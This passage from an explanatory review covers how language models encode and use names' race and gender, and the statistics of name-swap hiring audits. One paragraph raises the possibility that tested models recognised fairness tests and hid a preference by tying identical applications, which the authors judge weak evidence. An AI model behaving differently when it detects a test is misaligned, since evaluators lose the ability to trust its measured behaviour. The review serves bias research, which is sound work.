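Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects the internal predictions of three small open models. They formed 200 pairs of names matched on race and gender, with similar frequency and length, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. They placed the names in descriptions of a fellowship applicant, a job applicant, a patient and a borrower, and measured the probabilities of different adjectives at a chosen layer of each model. On average, single-token names shifted two to three percentage points of probability towards adjectives relevant to the task. These were words for competence for a job applicant but words such as "worried" and "ill" for a patient, so a single-token name is not always an advantage.

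The differences for job applicants and patients had reversed by the time the models produced an output. Splitting a name can therefore affect a comparison without predicting who will do better. The researchers also could not see how often each name appeared in each model's training data, so familiarity may explain some of the apparent effect of splitting.

A famous person can also influence what a model associates with their name. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) examined the associations models had learned for particular given names and found that changing a name in a reading-comprehension passage could change a model's answer.

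### Encoding, association and use

"The model knows that Lakisha is a Black woman's name" could mean several things. A model **encodes** a group if someone can recover the group from its activations. It **associates** the group with a trait if its representations of the two are close together, or if it tends to pair them when given a prompt designed to elicit associations. It **uses** the group in a decision if changing only the group information changes the decision.

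A model that summarises Emily Walsh's CV has to encode her probable gender to write "she has managed a team of six". It could do that without linking women to any trait that matters for the job. It could also link women with literature and still give her the same score as a man for an accounting post. The second premise in the argument from names to unequal decisions is about encoding and the third is about use, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for the other.

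### Finding a group direction

The simplest way to look for an encoded group is to compare averages. A researcher runs many texts through a model with women's names in them, runs the same texts with men's names, and records the activations at one layer. The group direction is the difference between the two averages:

*d* = mean activation with women's names − mean activation with men's names.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (2, 1) for women's names and (0, 1) for men's, the direction *d* is the difference between them, (2, 0). Multiplying an activation by *d*, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score for its position along that direction. The average woman's name scores 4 and the average man's name scores 0. A new name with the activation (1.5, 3) scores 3, which is nearer the women's average, and its second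 number doesn't affect the score because the second entry of *d* is 0.

A difference of averages reflects everything that differs between the two lists of names. If the Black names on a list are rarer than the White ones, the "race direction" will partly reflect how rare a name is. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, avoided this problem for gender by leaving names out of the first step. They took nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", placed them in thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and calculated the main direction in which the members of each pair differed.

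The researchers then placed 470 first names on that line, including many that both men and women have. In four open models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a name's position on the line correctly predicted its usual gender 68% to 81% of the time. Predictions from all the numbers in the activation were right 66% to 77% of the time, so the single line held most of the gender information they could extract. Positions on the line also matched the real share of women among a name's bearers. A name's position shifted with context, toward the feminine end in a sentence about a nurse and toward the masculine end in one about a comedian.

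When the models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, feminine names often raised the probability of occupations in which most workers are women. But a name's position on the line had only a limited correlation with the bias in the guesses, so An and colleagues did not recommend using the line to detect bias.

Race may be harder to reduce to one line. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) examined cues to race and ethnicity in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the information was spread over many internal features. The emphasis was more on geography in some models and more on language, culture or history in others.

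Two other interpretability studies from 2026 found that models can encode a person's group with little effect on their outputs. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), the prompts ended with a man's or a woman's name as a signature. A simple classifier could predict the name's gender from the model's activations with 72% accuracy (chance was 50%), but the name had no effect on the outputs. Writing style associated with men or women could be detected with over 97% accuracy, and it did change the outputs. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), stating the user's race or gender changed the level of user expertise encoded in the models' activations but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. Stating the user's income level changed both. Output tests alone would have missed the encoded associations with race and gender.

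### A race subspace that affects decisions

To show that a model uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the model's decision changes. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this with two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered yes or no to short applications for university admission or a job, in which only the name indicated race. In one set of admissions decisions, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with White names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names.

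Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace, a set of several hundred directions that together carry the information, instead of taking a difference of averages. Suppose one application is from Connor and another, with different grades, is from Lakesha. The researchers would copy part of the activations from Lakesha's application into Connor's. If that part contains what the model took from the name, the model should decide as if Connor's application had Lakesha's name on it. They adjusted which part to copy to make this happen as often as possible. In Gemma, copying 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at the final token gave the predicted answer in up to 85% of test cases, which were balanced between yes and no.

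The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average across all four races. They measured bias as how much decisions varied with race among applicants with identical qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Bias fell from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions (58%) and from 8.6 to 5.3 for jobs (38%). Roughly half of the bias in Gemma therefore passed through a part of the activations that the researchers could find and edit.

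Editing the subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, by 63% in a separate test. But when the same admissions information appeared as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit failed, reducing the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The edit also did no better than a crude control when the application stated the applicant's race. In Llama, the subspace was weaker, and editing it reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring. These models apparently had no general-purpose representation of race that they used for every prompt.

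The "race subspace" may also include features other than race, such as a name's rarity or the number of its tokens, because the search selected for any part of the activations that made the model behave as if the name had changed. To study biased decisions, the researchers first looked for prompts that produced them. Their results therefore don't indicate how often models are biased, though they do show how a name can affect a decision inside a model.

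### Models that reject stereotypes and still reproduce them

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in models whose internal numbers they could not see. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. On a standard set of questions that invite a stereotype but don't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said 98% of the time that the information was insufficient. Bai and colleagues then gave it and seven other models a word-association task. The prompt listed words such as "office" and "wedding", and the model had to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each.

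The bias score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype about women, plus the share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype about men, minus 1. It is 0 if the words show no pattern and 1 if every word follows the stereotype. In one response, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were arts or humanities, and five of the boy's seven were sciences or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

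Across the eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared, and the two that did not were those tested with Asian and Hispanic names. The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which also have negative uses unrelated to people. The association was weaker with African and Arab names but still present. The evidence for a name on a CV is therefore less dramatic than the paper's most quoted example, in which GPT-4 assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white".

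The researchers also had the models write profiles of two people and then decide, for instance, which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the executive job for candidates with White names and the secretarial job for those with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names. On average, the biases in decisions were smaller than those in word associations. Larger models had stronger associations but did not make more biased decisions.

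The design makes associations easy to find because the model must choose between Julia and Ben for every word, or give one candidate the better job. It cannot answer "neither" or treat the two candidates equally within a single answer. Software that scores CVs one at a time doesn't face that constraint, while software that ranks them side by side comes closer to it.

Newer results are mixed. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts a psychological test, and finds such associations in some models but not others. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all.

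Age has received less attention than gender or race. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) described an early method for discovering biases automatically. Applied to a list of American first names, the method revealed age stereotypes in word embeddings, along with racial, gender and religious ones. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models that run on consumer hardware choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Over 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race, and the preferences varied greatly with the sentence. This test too was a forced choice, and it measured preferences between names rather than judgements of people's work.

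### What post-training changes

Post-training can change how a model uses group information without removing that information from its activations, because it targets the model's answers. Developers show the model good answers or reward it for producing them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. This process does not directly penalise activations for encoding gender.

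If a model scored a CV as 0.8 × (skills) + 0.1 × (position along the gender direction), and its developers penalised scores that change with gender, training could push the 0.1 towards zero. The penalty doesn't require erasing the position itself, which the model still uses to choose pronouns. Researchers could then find gender in the activations as easily as before, even though swapping names no longer affected the score. But the weight may be zero only for prompts that resemble those used in post-training. Bias may therefore still appear in a word-association game, even if it doesn't appear in answers to a direct question about women and science.

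Comparisons of models with and without post-training fit this account. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained ones did. Nayeem and Rafiei compared versions of the same models before and after post-training. The tokeniser stayed the same, but the difference between names kept as one token and names split into several sometimes persisted, sometimes weakened and sometimes reversed.

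Further training does not always remove the effect on behaviour. An and Rudinger trained BERT on a set of social questions expanded to 16 times its original size, in which every kind of name appeared equally often. The model's errors still revealed the names' race, gender and token length almost as clearly as before. They concluded that the differences came mainly from the original training on raw text.

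## The name-swap test and how to read its results

The third premise in the argument that names lead to unequal decisions is that a name changes a model's judgement of identical content. A tester can check this from the model's answers alone. A name-swap test needs little more than some CVs, a list of names and a short program, but mistakes in the design or the arithmetic can make a fair model look biased or hide a real bias.

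### The procedure

The tester starts with a set of base CVs, removes the names and anything else that hints at a group, and matches each CV with a job advertisement. The tester also needs a list with several names for each group. In a fully crossed design, every CV appears under every name, so 12 CVs and 40 names make 480 documents. Each document goes to the model in a separate request with the same instructions. The tester then compares the answers that the same CV received under different names.

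Full crossing prevents a tester from mistaking a difference between CVs for a difference between names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe making this mistake in a side experiment on the wording of instructions. Their program had assigned weaker applications to Black names. These applications averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original instructions, against 3.39 for those with White names. Under one new wording, Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

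Random assignment is an alternative when full crossing would take too many requests. Gao and colleagues made four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a randomly chosen Black-coded name and the other a White-coded one.

### The callback gap and McNemar's test

For one of their models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them the model advanced only the applicant with the White-coded name, and in 443 it advanced only the one with the Black-coded name. In the other 22,628 it treated both applicants the same way. Those pairs add equally to both groups' callback rates, so the callback gap depends only on the pairs with different decisions:

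gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 × 100 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If the race associated with a name made no difference, a pair with different decisions would be equally likely to favour either applicant, and the 1,396 such pairs would split roughly 698 to 698. With *b* pairs favouring one group and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

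χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for counts being whole numbers. A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of an imbalance, though not necessarily a large one. The name changed the outcome in 5.8% of pairs, and about a third of those changes favoured the Black-coded name.

The share of pairs with different decisions is the flip rate. Many studies report it as a measure of bias, but it can mislead because it counts flips in both directions. Another model in the same study, GPT-oss-120b, had a flip rate of 11.7%, twice as high. But 1,382 of its flips favoured the White-coded name and 1,421 the Black-coded one. The test statistic is only 0.5, which indicates symmetric instability rather than directional bias. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly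 a million CV summaries written by language models. Summaries framed identical experience differently depending on the name, but no group consistently did better.

### The noise floor

Some flips happen by chance, not because of the name. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same CV can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. The noise floor is how often this happens when the tester changes nothing.

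Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how the noise floor and the flip rate are related. If a model advances a CV with probability *p*, two runs of that CV will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For a CV that the model advances with probability *p*₁ under one name and *p*₂ under another,

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

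Suppose a model advances a CV 60% of the time when the name is Emily and 50% of the time when it is Lakisha. Rerunning the CV with the same name would be expected to flip the decision 48% of the time for Emily and 50% for Lakisha, an average noise floor of 49%. Swapping the names would be expected to flip it 50% of the time, so a ten-point disadvantage for Lakisha adds only one point. If the model advanced the CV 40% of the time for Emily and 30% for Lakisha, the expected flip rate would be 46%, which is lower than the noise floor of 48% for Emily alone. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. McNemar's test is better at finding a consistent disadvantage because it uses the direction of each flip, but it can still miss biases that favour one group on some CVs and the other group on others.

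Noise floors vary widely between decisions and between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. The instructions gave no criteria for that caution, which may explain part of the disagreement. Across six models, average floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the developer nor the model's size predicted them.

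Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its choices, to zero. This removed all disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent results in 22 of 960 comparisons. One possible reason is rounding, which can vary when different hardware and software add the same numbers in a different order. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports that two software packages running one model on the same chip, at reduced numerical precision, flipped the decisions for mostly different people. Only 19% of everyone affected had their decisions flipped under both packages.

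A temperature of zero also changes what the test measures. If an employer's system chooses partly at random, a name that lowers a candidate's chance from 51% to 49% hardly matters. At temperature zero, the same shift would change the answer from always yes to always no.

Rerunning an unchanged CV measures only the model's randomness. Other controls test whether the model reacts to any new name, or to any edit at all. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes swaps within a group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If replacing Keisha with Aaliyah changes as many decisions as replacing Keisha with Emily, the changes are not evidence of a response to race. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each name swap with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text.

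### Why names are the sample

If a tester makes 100,000 requests using five names for each of two groups, the result is still based on only ten names. More requests give a more precise estimate of how the model treats those ten, but they don't show how it would treat other names associated with the same groups.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose names within a group differ in their average score with a standard deviation of 2 points, and individual scores vary by another 5 points for other reasons. With *k* names per group and *n* scores per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

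√[2 × (2²/*k* + 5²/*n*)].

With five names and 5,000 scores per group, the standard error is 1.27 points. Collecting a hundred times as many scores reduces it only to 1.26, while spreading the original 5,000 scores across 50 names reduces it to 0.41.

Psychologists have the same problem when they show people a few faces or names and draw conclusions about whole groups. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) states that researchers seldom account for how they sample such materials, despite numerous warnings.

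*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on whether requests or names are counted as the sample. Language models acted as venture capitalists and decided how much to invest in a start-up, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Each run used 5,400 requests but only 36 names, six for each of six origins. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A year later the difference had disappeared. The p-value for this change, meaning the probability of a change at least that large by chance, was below 0.001 when Facchini treated every request as independent, but 0.13 when names were the sample. Both p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

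Facchini also repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time. In 13 of 16 runs, this reversed the direction of a comparison between origins, though only where the original difference was small. Individual names mattered much less in the study by Vohra and Ravikiran, which used 40 combinations of first name and surname. Leaving out any one of them changed the main results by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. A tester cannot know in advance how much individual names will affect the results.

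The statistic of 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo has this limitation. Gao and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their gap, 1.82 to 2.43 points, by resampling job postings rather than names, so the result is strong evidence about the names on their lists but weaker evidence about other names.

Using more names does not always improve the test, however. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that advice to use dozens or hundreds of stimuli neglects how researchers choose them. A long list of names would make a poor test if readers did not associate those names with the intended group.

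### Many comparisons and small effects

A study with several groups, models and tasks involves many comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 36 independent comparisons have an 84% chance of producing at least one false positive, even if names have no effect on the model's output.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 models, Gao and colleagues needed a p-value below 0.0036 instead of 0.05, and two of their results no longer counted as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/*m*, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. If only one of 36 comparisons shows a real effect, its p-value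 usually has to be below about 0.0014.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to find bias as proof that there is none. A small test will miss most real effects, so testers should state the smallest effect they could reliably detect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, use the formula

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*,

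where *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The figure 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, each pair scores 1, 0 or −1 depending on which applicant, if either, the model favoured, and the standard deviation of these scores, *s*, is about 0.24. With 24,024 pairs, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.43 percentage points. With 200 pairs it would be 4.8 points, so a test of that size would probably have missed the 2.12-point gap. In the first of their two studies, Young and Matthews found no significant differences in how often models recommended strong opioids, but they acknowledge they could not exclude differences of about 20 points.

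An equivalence test is the proper way to support a claim of no meaningful difference. The tester decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin in either direction. If the margin is one point, an interval from −0.5 to 0.4 points would support the claim but an interval from −3 to 3 would not, although both include zero.

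### A test in three settings and three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran set out to explain why name-swap tests give conflicting results about the direction of bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

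The study used 12 invented applications for each setting. Each application appeared under 40 full names, five for every combination of gender and four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the applications in three formats: rating one from 1 to 5, giving a yes-or-no decision, or ranking four with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, the study used 40,726 requests.

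In each setting and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's. None of these 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The main planned test compared ratings with rankings in hiring to see whether Black names did better in ratings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

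When the four applications were identical except for names of different races, the models tied them every time. They also tied every set of four that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Because the ties were not specific to race, they are weak evidence that the models noticed the test and hid a preference.

To check whether the models could recognise a test, the researchers showed each one its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. Given a list of options, the models identified every obvious race comparison as a test of fairness. When answering in their own words, they did so 89% of the time, both for these comparisons and for those that varied only hobbies or neighbourhoods. Identical applications and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the ties.

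The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons, each with four applications of different quality. Each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models never ranked any of these applications as tied. When they described the comparisons in their own words, they called only 2% of them fairness tests. When they chose from a list of options that included fairness, they picked it for 70%. They also picked it from the same list for 74% of similar comparisons in which all four names came from one group, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

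**Position.** In the disguised rankings, the application listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. Position can matter far more in other tasks. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that repeating a large set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes with a different random shuffle changed 0.52% of the answers. Reversing the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of the answers from some models without post-training. A tester who always lists Emily before Lakisha could mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

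To check that their method could find bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The method therefore works for moderate effects, but this check does not show that it can detect effects as small as those in the aid study.

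The equivalence tests are stronger evidence. In the aid study, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.090 rating points. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an advantage that large in all three settings, though only narrowly in hiring, where an advantage of up to 0.084 remained possible. They estimated advantages of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and both uncorrected intervals lay just above zero. A small advantage for Black names in ratings is therefore quite plausible.

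For rankings, the benchmark was a published penalty of 0.067 places. The researchers added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing their first results, and could then rule out a penalty above 0.052 places for Black names in hiring. But the penalty in the aid study fell on Asian names, so this result does not rule out the same effect in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest penalties the researchers could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could easily have missed one of 0.067.

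The result also depends on whether the model can rank applications as tied. A model that has to put identical applications in order must choose arbitrarily, which can create an apparent preference, as it can with anonymised CVs. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, but the aid study required a strict order, which may explain part of the original reversal. When they reran the aid study's materials, the effects went in the same directions as the published ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm them.

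The researchers used only names to signal race and did not check whether the models associated the names with race. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to make that connection, so the study is good evidence against large name effects in these five models, but not against racial bias in general.

### Ten ways of measuring bias

Name swaps are only one way to look for bias, and employers may want to know which of several models is the least biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten tests of workplace gender bias to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the test, the models answered questions that invited stereotypes, described imaginary workers, decided whom a pronoun referred to, or chose between two equally qualified candidates.

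Guey and colleagues report that eight of the ten tests detected bias. On the other two, nearly all the models gave neutral answers. Eight is a generous count, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the models' scores and ignored their signs. Random scores of +0.1 and −0.1 would average 0.1 by this method, not zero. Discrim-Eval, the test most like an ordinary name-swap test, averaged 0.04 on this measure but 0.00 with signs included, and the direction of its bias was unstable. The better evidence comes from the five tests that showed a sizeable bias in a consistent direction.

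In those five tests, models favoured women when choosing a candidate or taking a side on paired statements, but followed male stereotypes when describing workers, interpreting pronouns or answering an opinion survey. A similar follow-up on social class produced the most lopsided result, with models choosing the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

Which models were most biased also depended on the test. Mistral Large had the strongest male stereotypes when it described workers and interpreted pronouns, but it showed no bias in the choice between candidates. Qwen3-235B had the largest bias in that choice, in favour of women. Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. Across eight tests and nine models it was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 expected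 from random rankings.

Part of the problem is that most of the tests were too short to rank similar models reliably. When the researchers split each test in half, the two halves often produced rankings with little in common. They estimated that the test of choosing between candidates would need about 38 questions instead of 12, and another test about 1,000 instead of 32. Adding six weaker models made some tests more internally consistent but did not make them agree with one another. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things. With so few models, they could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. They also used their own reconstructions of the tests and did not include race.

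A bias test is therefore more useful to an employer if it resembles the employer's own task. A model that treats names equally when it scores CVs one at a time may not do so when it ranks them, so an employer should not choose a model just because it has the best score on one test.

### What a sound test must report

A reader needs the following information to judge a name-swap result:

- **The materials.** The report should list the names and say how the tester checked what people or models associate with them. It should also give the number of base CVs and explain how names and CVs were matched.
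- **The exact system and date.** Facchini sent identical prompts to GPT-4.1 a year apart, under the same version name, and got a significantly different overall pattern of effects. A result from last year may not describe the model an employer uses today.
- **The settings and format.** These include the full prompt, the temperature, the order of candidates and whether the model could declare a tie. They should match the way the employer uses the system.
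- **Flips in both directions.** The counts allow readers to calculate the callback gap and McNemar's statistic themselves. The margin of error should reflect the number of names as well as the number of CVs.
- **The noise floor.** Testers should measure it separately for each kind of decision and for both groups of names.
- **All the comparisons.** A report should include those that found nothing, the correction for multiple tests and the smallest effect the test could detect.
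- **Refusals and unusable answers.** When Guey and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to choose between a male and a female candidate, it refused every time, so it had no score on that test. In one of Facchini's runs, badly formatted answers were concentrated among certain groups, including founders with minority names, and discarding them would have biased the result.

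## Whether a difference between names is a difference between groups

A well-run name-swap test can show that a model scores a CV lower under the name Lakisha Washington than under the name Emily Walsh. Calling that racial bias takes a further inference:

1. Only the name changed.
2. The name conveys the group.
3. So the group caused the difference.

A name test assumes that the CVs differ only in the name and that the reader connects the name with a group. The first assumption holds for the text of the CV if the tester also changes the email address and anything else that repeats the name. The second depends on the name and the reader. Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to connect a first name with a race.

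The conclusion follows from the two premises only if the name conveys nothing else that affects the judgement. Critics have mostly attacked this assumption.

### Class and the other things a name conveys

In Germany the name Kevin suggests a lower social class, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024). Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, so a reader's guess about the person's gender depends on where they think the person is from. American names also suggest class, age and foreignness. Critics say that if a model rates an applicant called Lakisha lower because her name suggests a poor family, the test has found class bias and mislabelled it as racial bias. Some economists argue that employers would be no keener on an applicant called Cleatus, a stereotypically poor White name, than on one called Jamal.

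The economist Evan Rose, who helped to run the experiment on 108 large companies, states the missing assumption formally. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, treats a name as a "racial instrument", something that changes the race a decision-maker perceives without affecting the decision in any other way. If *r* is the perceived race and *Y*(*r*, *Z*) is the decision about an applicant with the name *Z*, then swapping *Z* for another name *Z*′ must change *r*, but for any fixed *r*,

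*Y*(*r*, *Z*) = *Y*(*r*, *Z*′).

Testers have three main ways to defend this assumption. One is to use **many names per group**, which averages out the quirks of individual names. For example, Johfre's respondents imagined Greg as nine years older than Jamal, but a longer list could include White names that sound younger. A longer list does not help with an association that most of a group's names share. If readers assume that people with Black names are poorer, a hundred Black names will suggest poverty about as strongly as five do.

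A tester can instead **match names on class**, choosing Black and White names whose bearers have similarly educated mothers, but people may not associate those names with the intended race. In birth records that Rose takes from Gaddis's data, about 80% of girls named Bria and about 80% of those named Tamika have Black mothers, but the mothers of girls named Bria are nearly four times as likely to have some college education. Close to 90% of respondents associated Tamika with being Black, while fewer than 30% did so for Bria.

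A hypothetical model ignores class and takes up to five points off a CV, in proportion to how strongly the name reads as Black. Emily, a name almost nobody reads as Black, scores 82. If Bria counts as 30% and Tamika as 90%, Bria loses 1.5 points and scores 80.5, while Tamika loses 4.5 and scores 77.5. A tester who relied on birth records would wrongly attribute the three-point gap between Bria and Tamika to class. Another tester, who compared Emily only with Bria to hold class steady, would find a gap of 1.5 points instead of the 4.5 between Emily and Tamika, and would wrongly conclude that class explained two-thirds of the original gap.

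Rose suggests measuring how readers perceive each name and rescaling the score gap accordingly. Here, 1.5 divided by 0.3 and 4.5 divided by 0.9 both give the correct penalty of five points. But the same three scores would also fit a model that ignored race and penalised names associated with little schooling. To distinguish the two models, the tester needs a name that readers see as White and poor. That name would score about 82 if only race mattered and well below 82 if only class mattered.

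**Estimates for single names** extend that comparison to a whole list. If class drives the results, scores should rise with the class associated with each name, both within and between races. Bertrand and Mullainathan's weak check on human employers found no such pattern, and the rates that Kline and colleagues estimated for single names varied too little within each race for a strong one. That is good evidence against class as the main explanation of those employers' behaviour, but it isn't evidence about language models. A tester would have to repeat the analysis for each model, which is easy because a model can score the same CV under hundreds of names.

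### Can race be a cause?

In these replies, class is a confounder to be removed from a test of race. Some philosophers and legal scholars object that beliefs about class are part of what people perceive when they perceive race. This disagreement stems from an older dispute about whether race can cause anything in the sense that experimenters use.

In an experiment, a cause is something a researcher could change while keeping everything else the same. The statistician Paul Holland put this as "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can change an applicant's race just before an interview. Imagining that she had been born into another race doesn't solve the problem, because she would have had a different life and might never have applied for the job.

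Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by treating the decision-maker, rather than the applicant, as the subject of the experiment. An experimenter can't change a person's race but can change what an employer perceives it to be. The treatment then happens at a definite time. Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The researcher may hold fixed whatever happened earlier, including the applicant's schooling. Correspondence audits fit this account well, and so do name-swap tests, in which the name usually comes at the top of the page.

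In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can separate. These might include skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name. Nobody can change all of them, but an experimenter can change one and measure the effect. This explains why two sound experiments on race can get different results, since they may have changed different elements. But it doesn't explain why changing Emily to Lakisha tests for racial discrimination while changing Emily to Hannah does not.

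### Why identical CVs may not make identical candidates

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the shared assumption that an experimenter can change race, or a sign of it, and leave everything else the same. She starts from the view that slavery, segregation and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning. On that view, a name is a sign of a social position, and the position affects how people read everything else about the person.

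Suppose two CVs, one from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant, each list a high-school diploma. No version of this credential is neutral. Because of segregation and neglect, schools in Black neighbourhoods have often been worse, so an employer may assume that the Black applicant's diploma is worth less. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly White school on both CVs, but then the Black applicant would be unusual, and the employer might make other assumptions about them. In another of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a man and a woman apply for jobs with the same CV and in identical skirts, but only the man is breaking a convention.

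In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop the argument against Greiner and Rubin's approach. If a Black-sounding name leads people to form beliefs about income and criminal records, as several experiments have found, those beliefs are part of perceiving race, so a researcher who removes them removes part of the treatment. Matching two people on a fact also doesn't always make them more alike. If a prosecutor reads that a Black man and a White man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location seems surprising only for the White man.

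Language models have a fairly literal counterpart to this, since a model may internally represent "five years at a youth centre" differently when the applicant is named Lakisha than when she is named Emily.

Kohler-Hausmann considers audits valuable evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. Proving an effect by experiment is not enough, since nobody would call it racial discrimination if a perfect experiment proved that an employer disliked freckles. A researcher who chooses what to match is therefore deciding which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and should defend that choice openly.

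### Names as signals, and race as a summary

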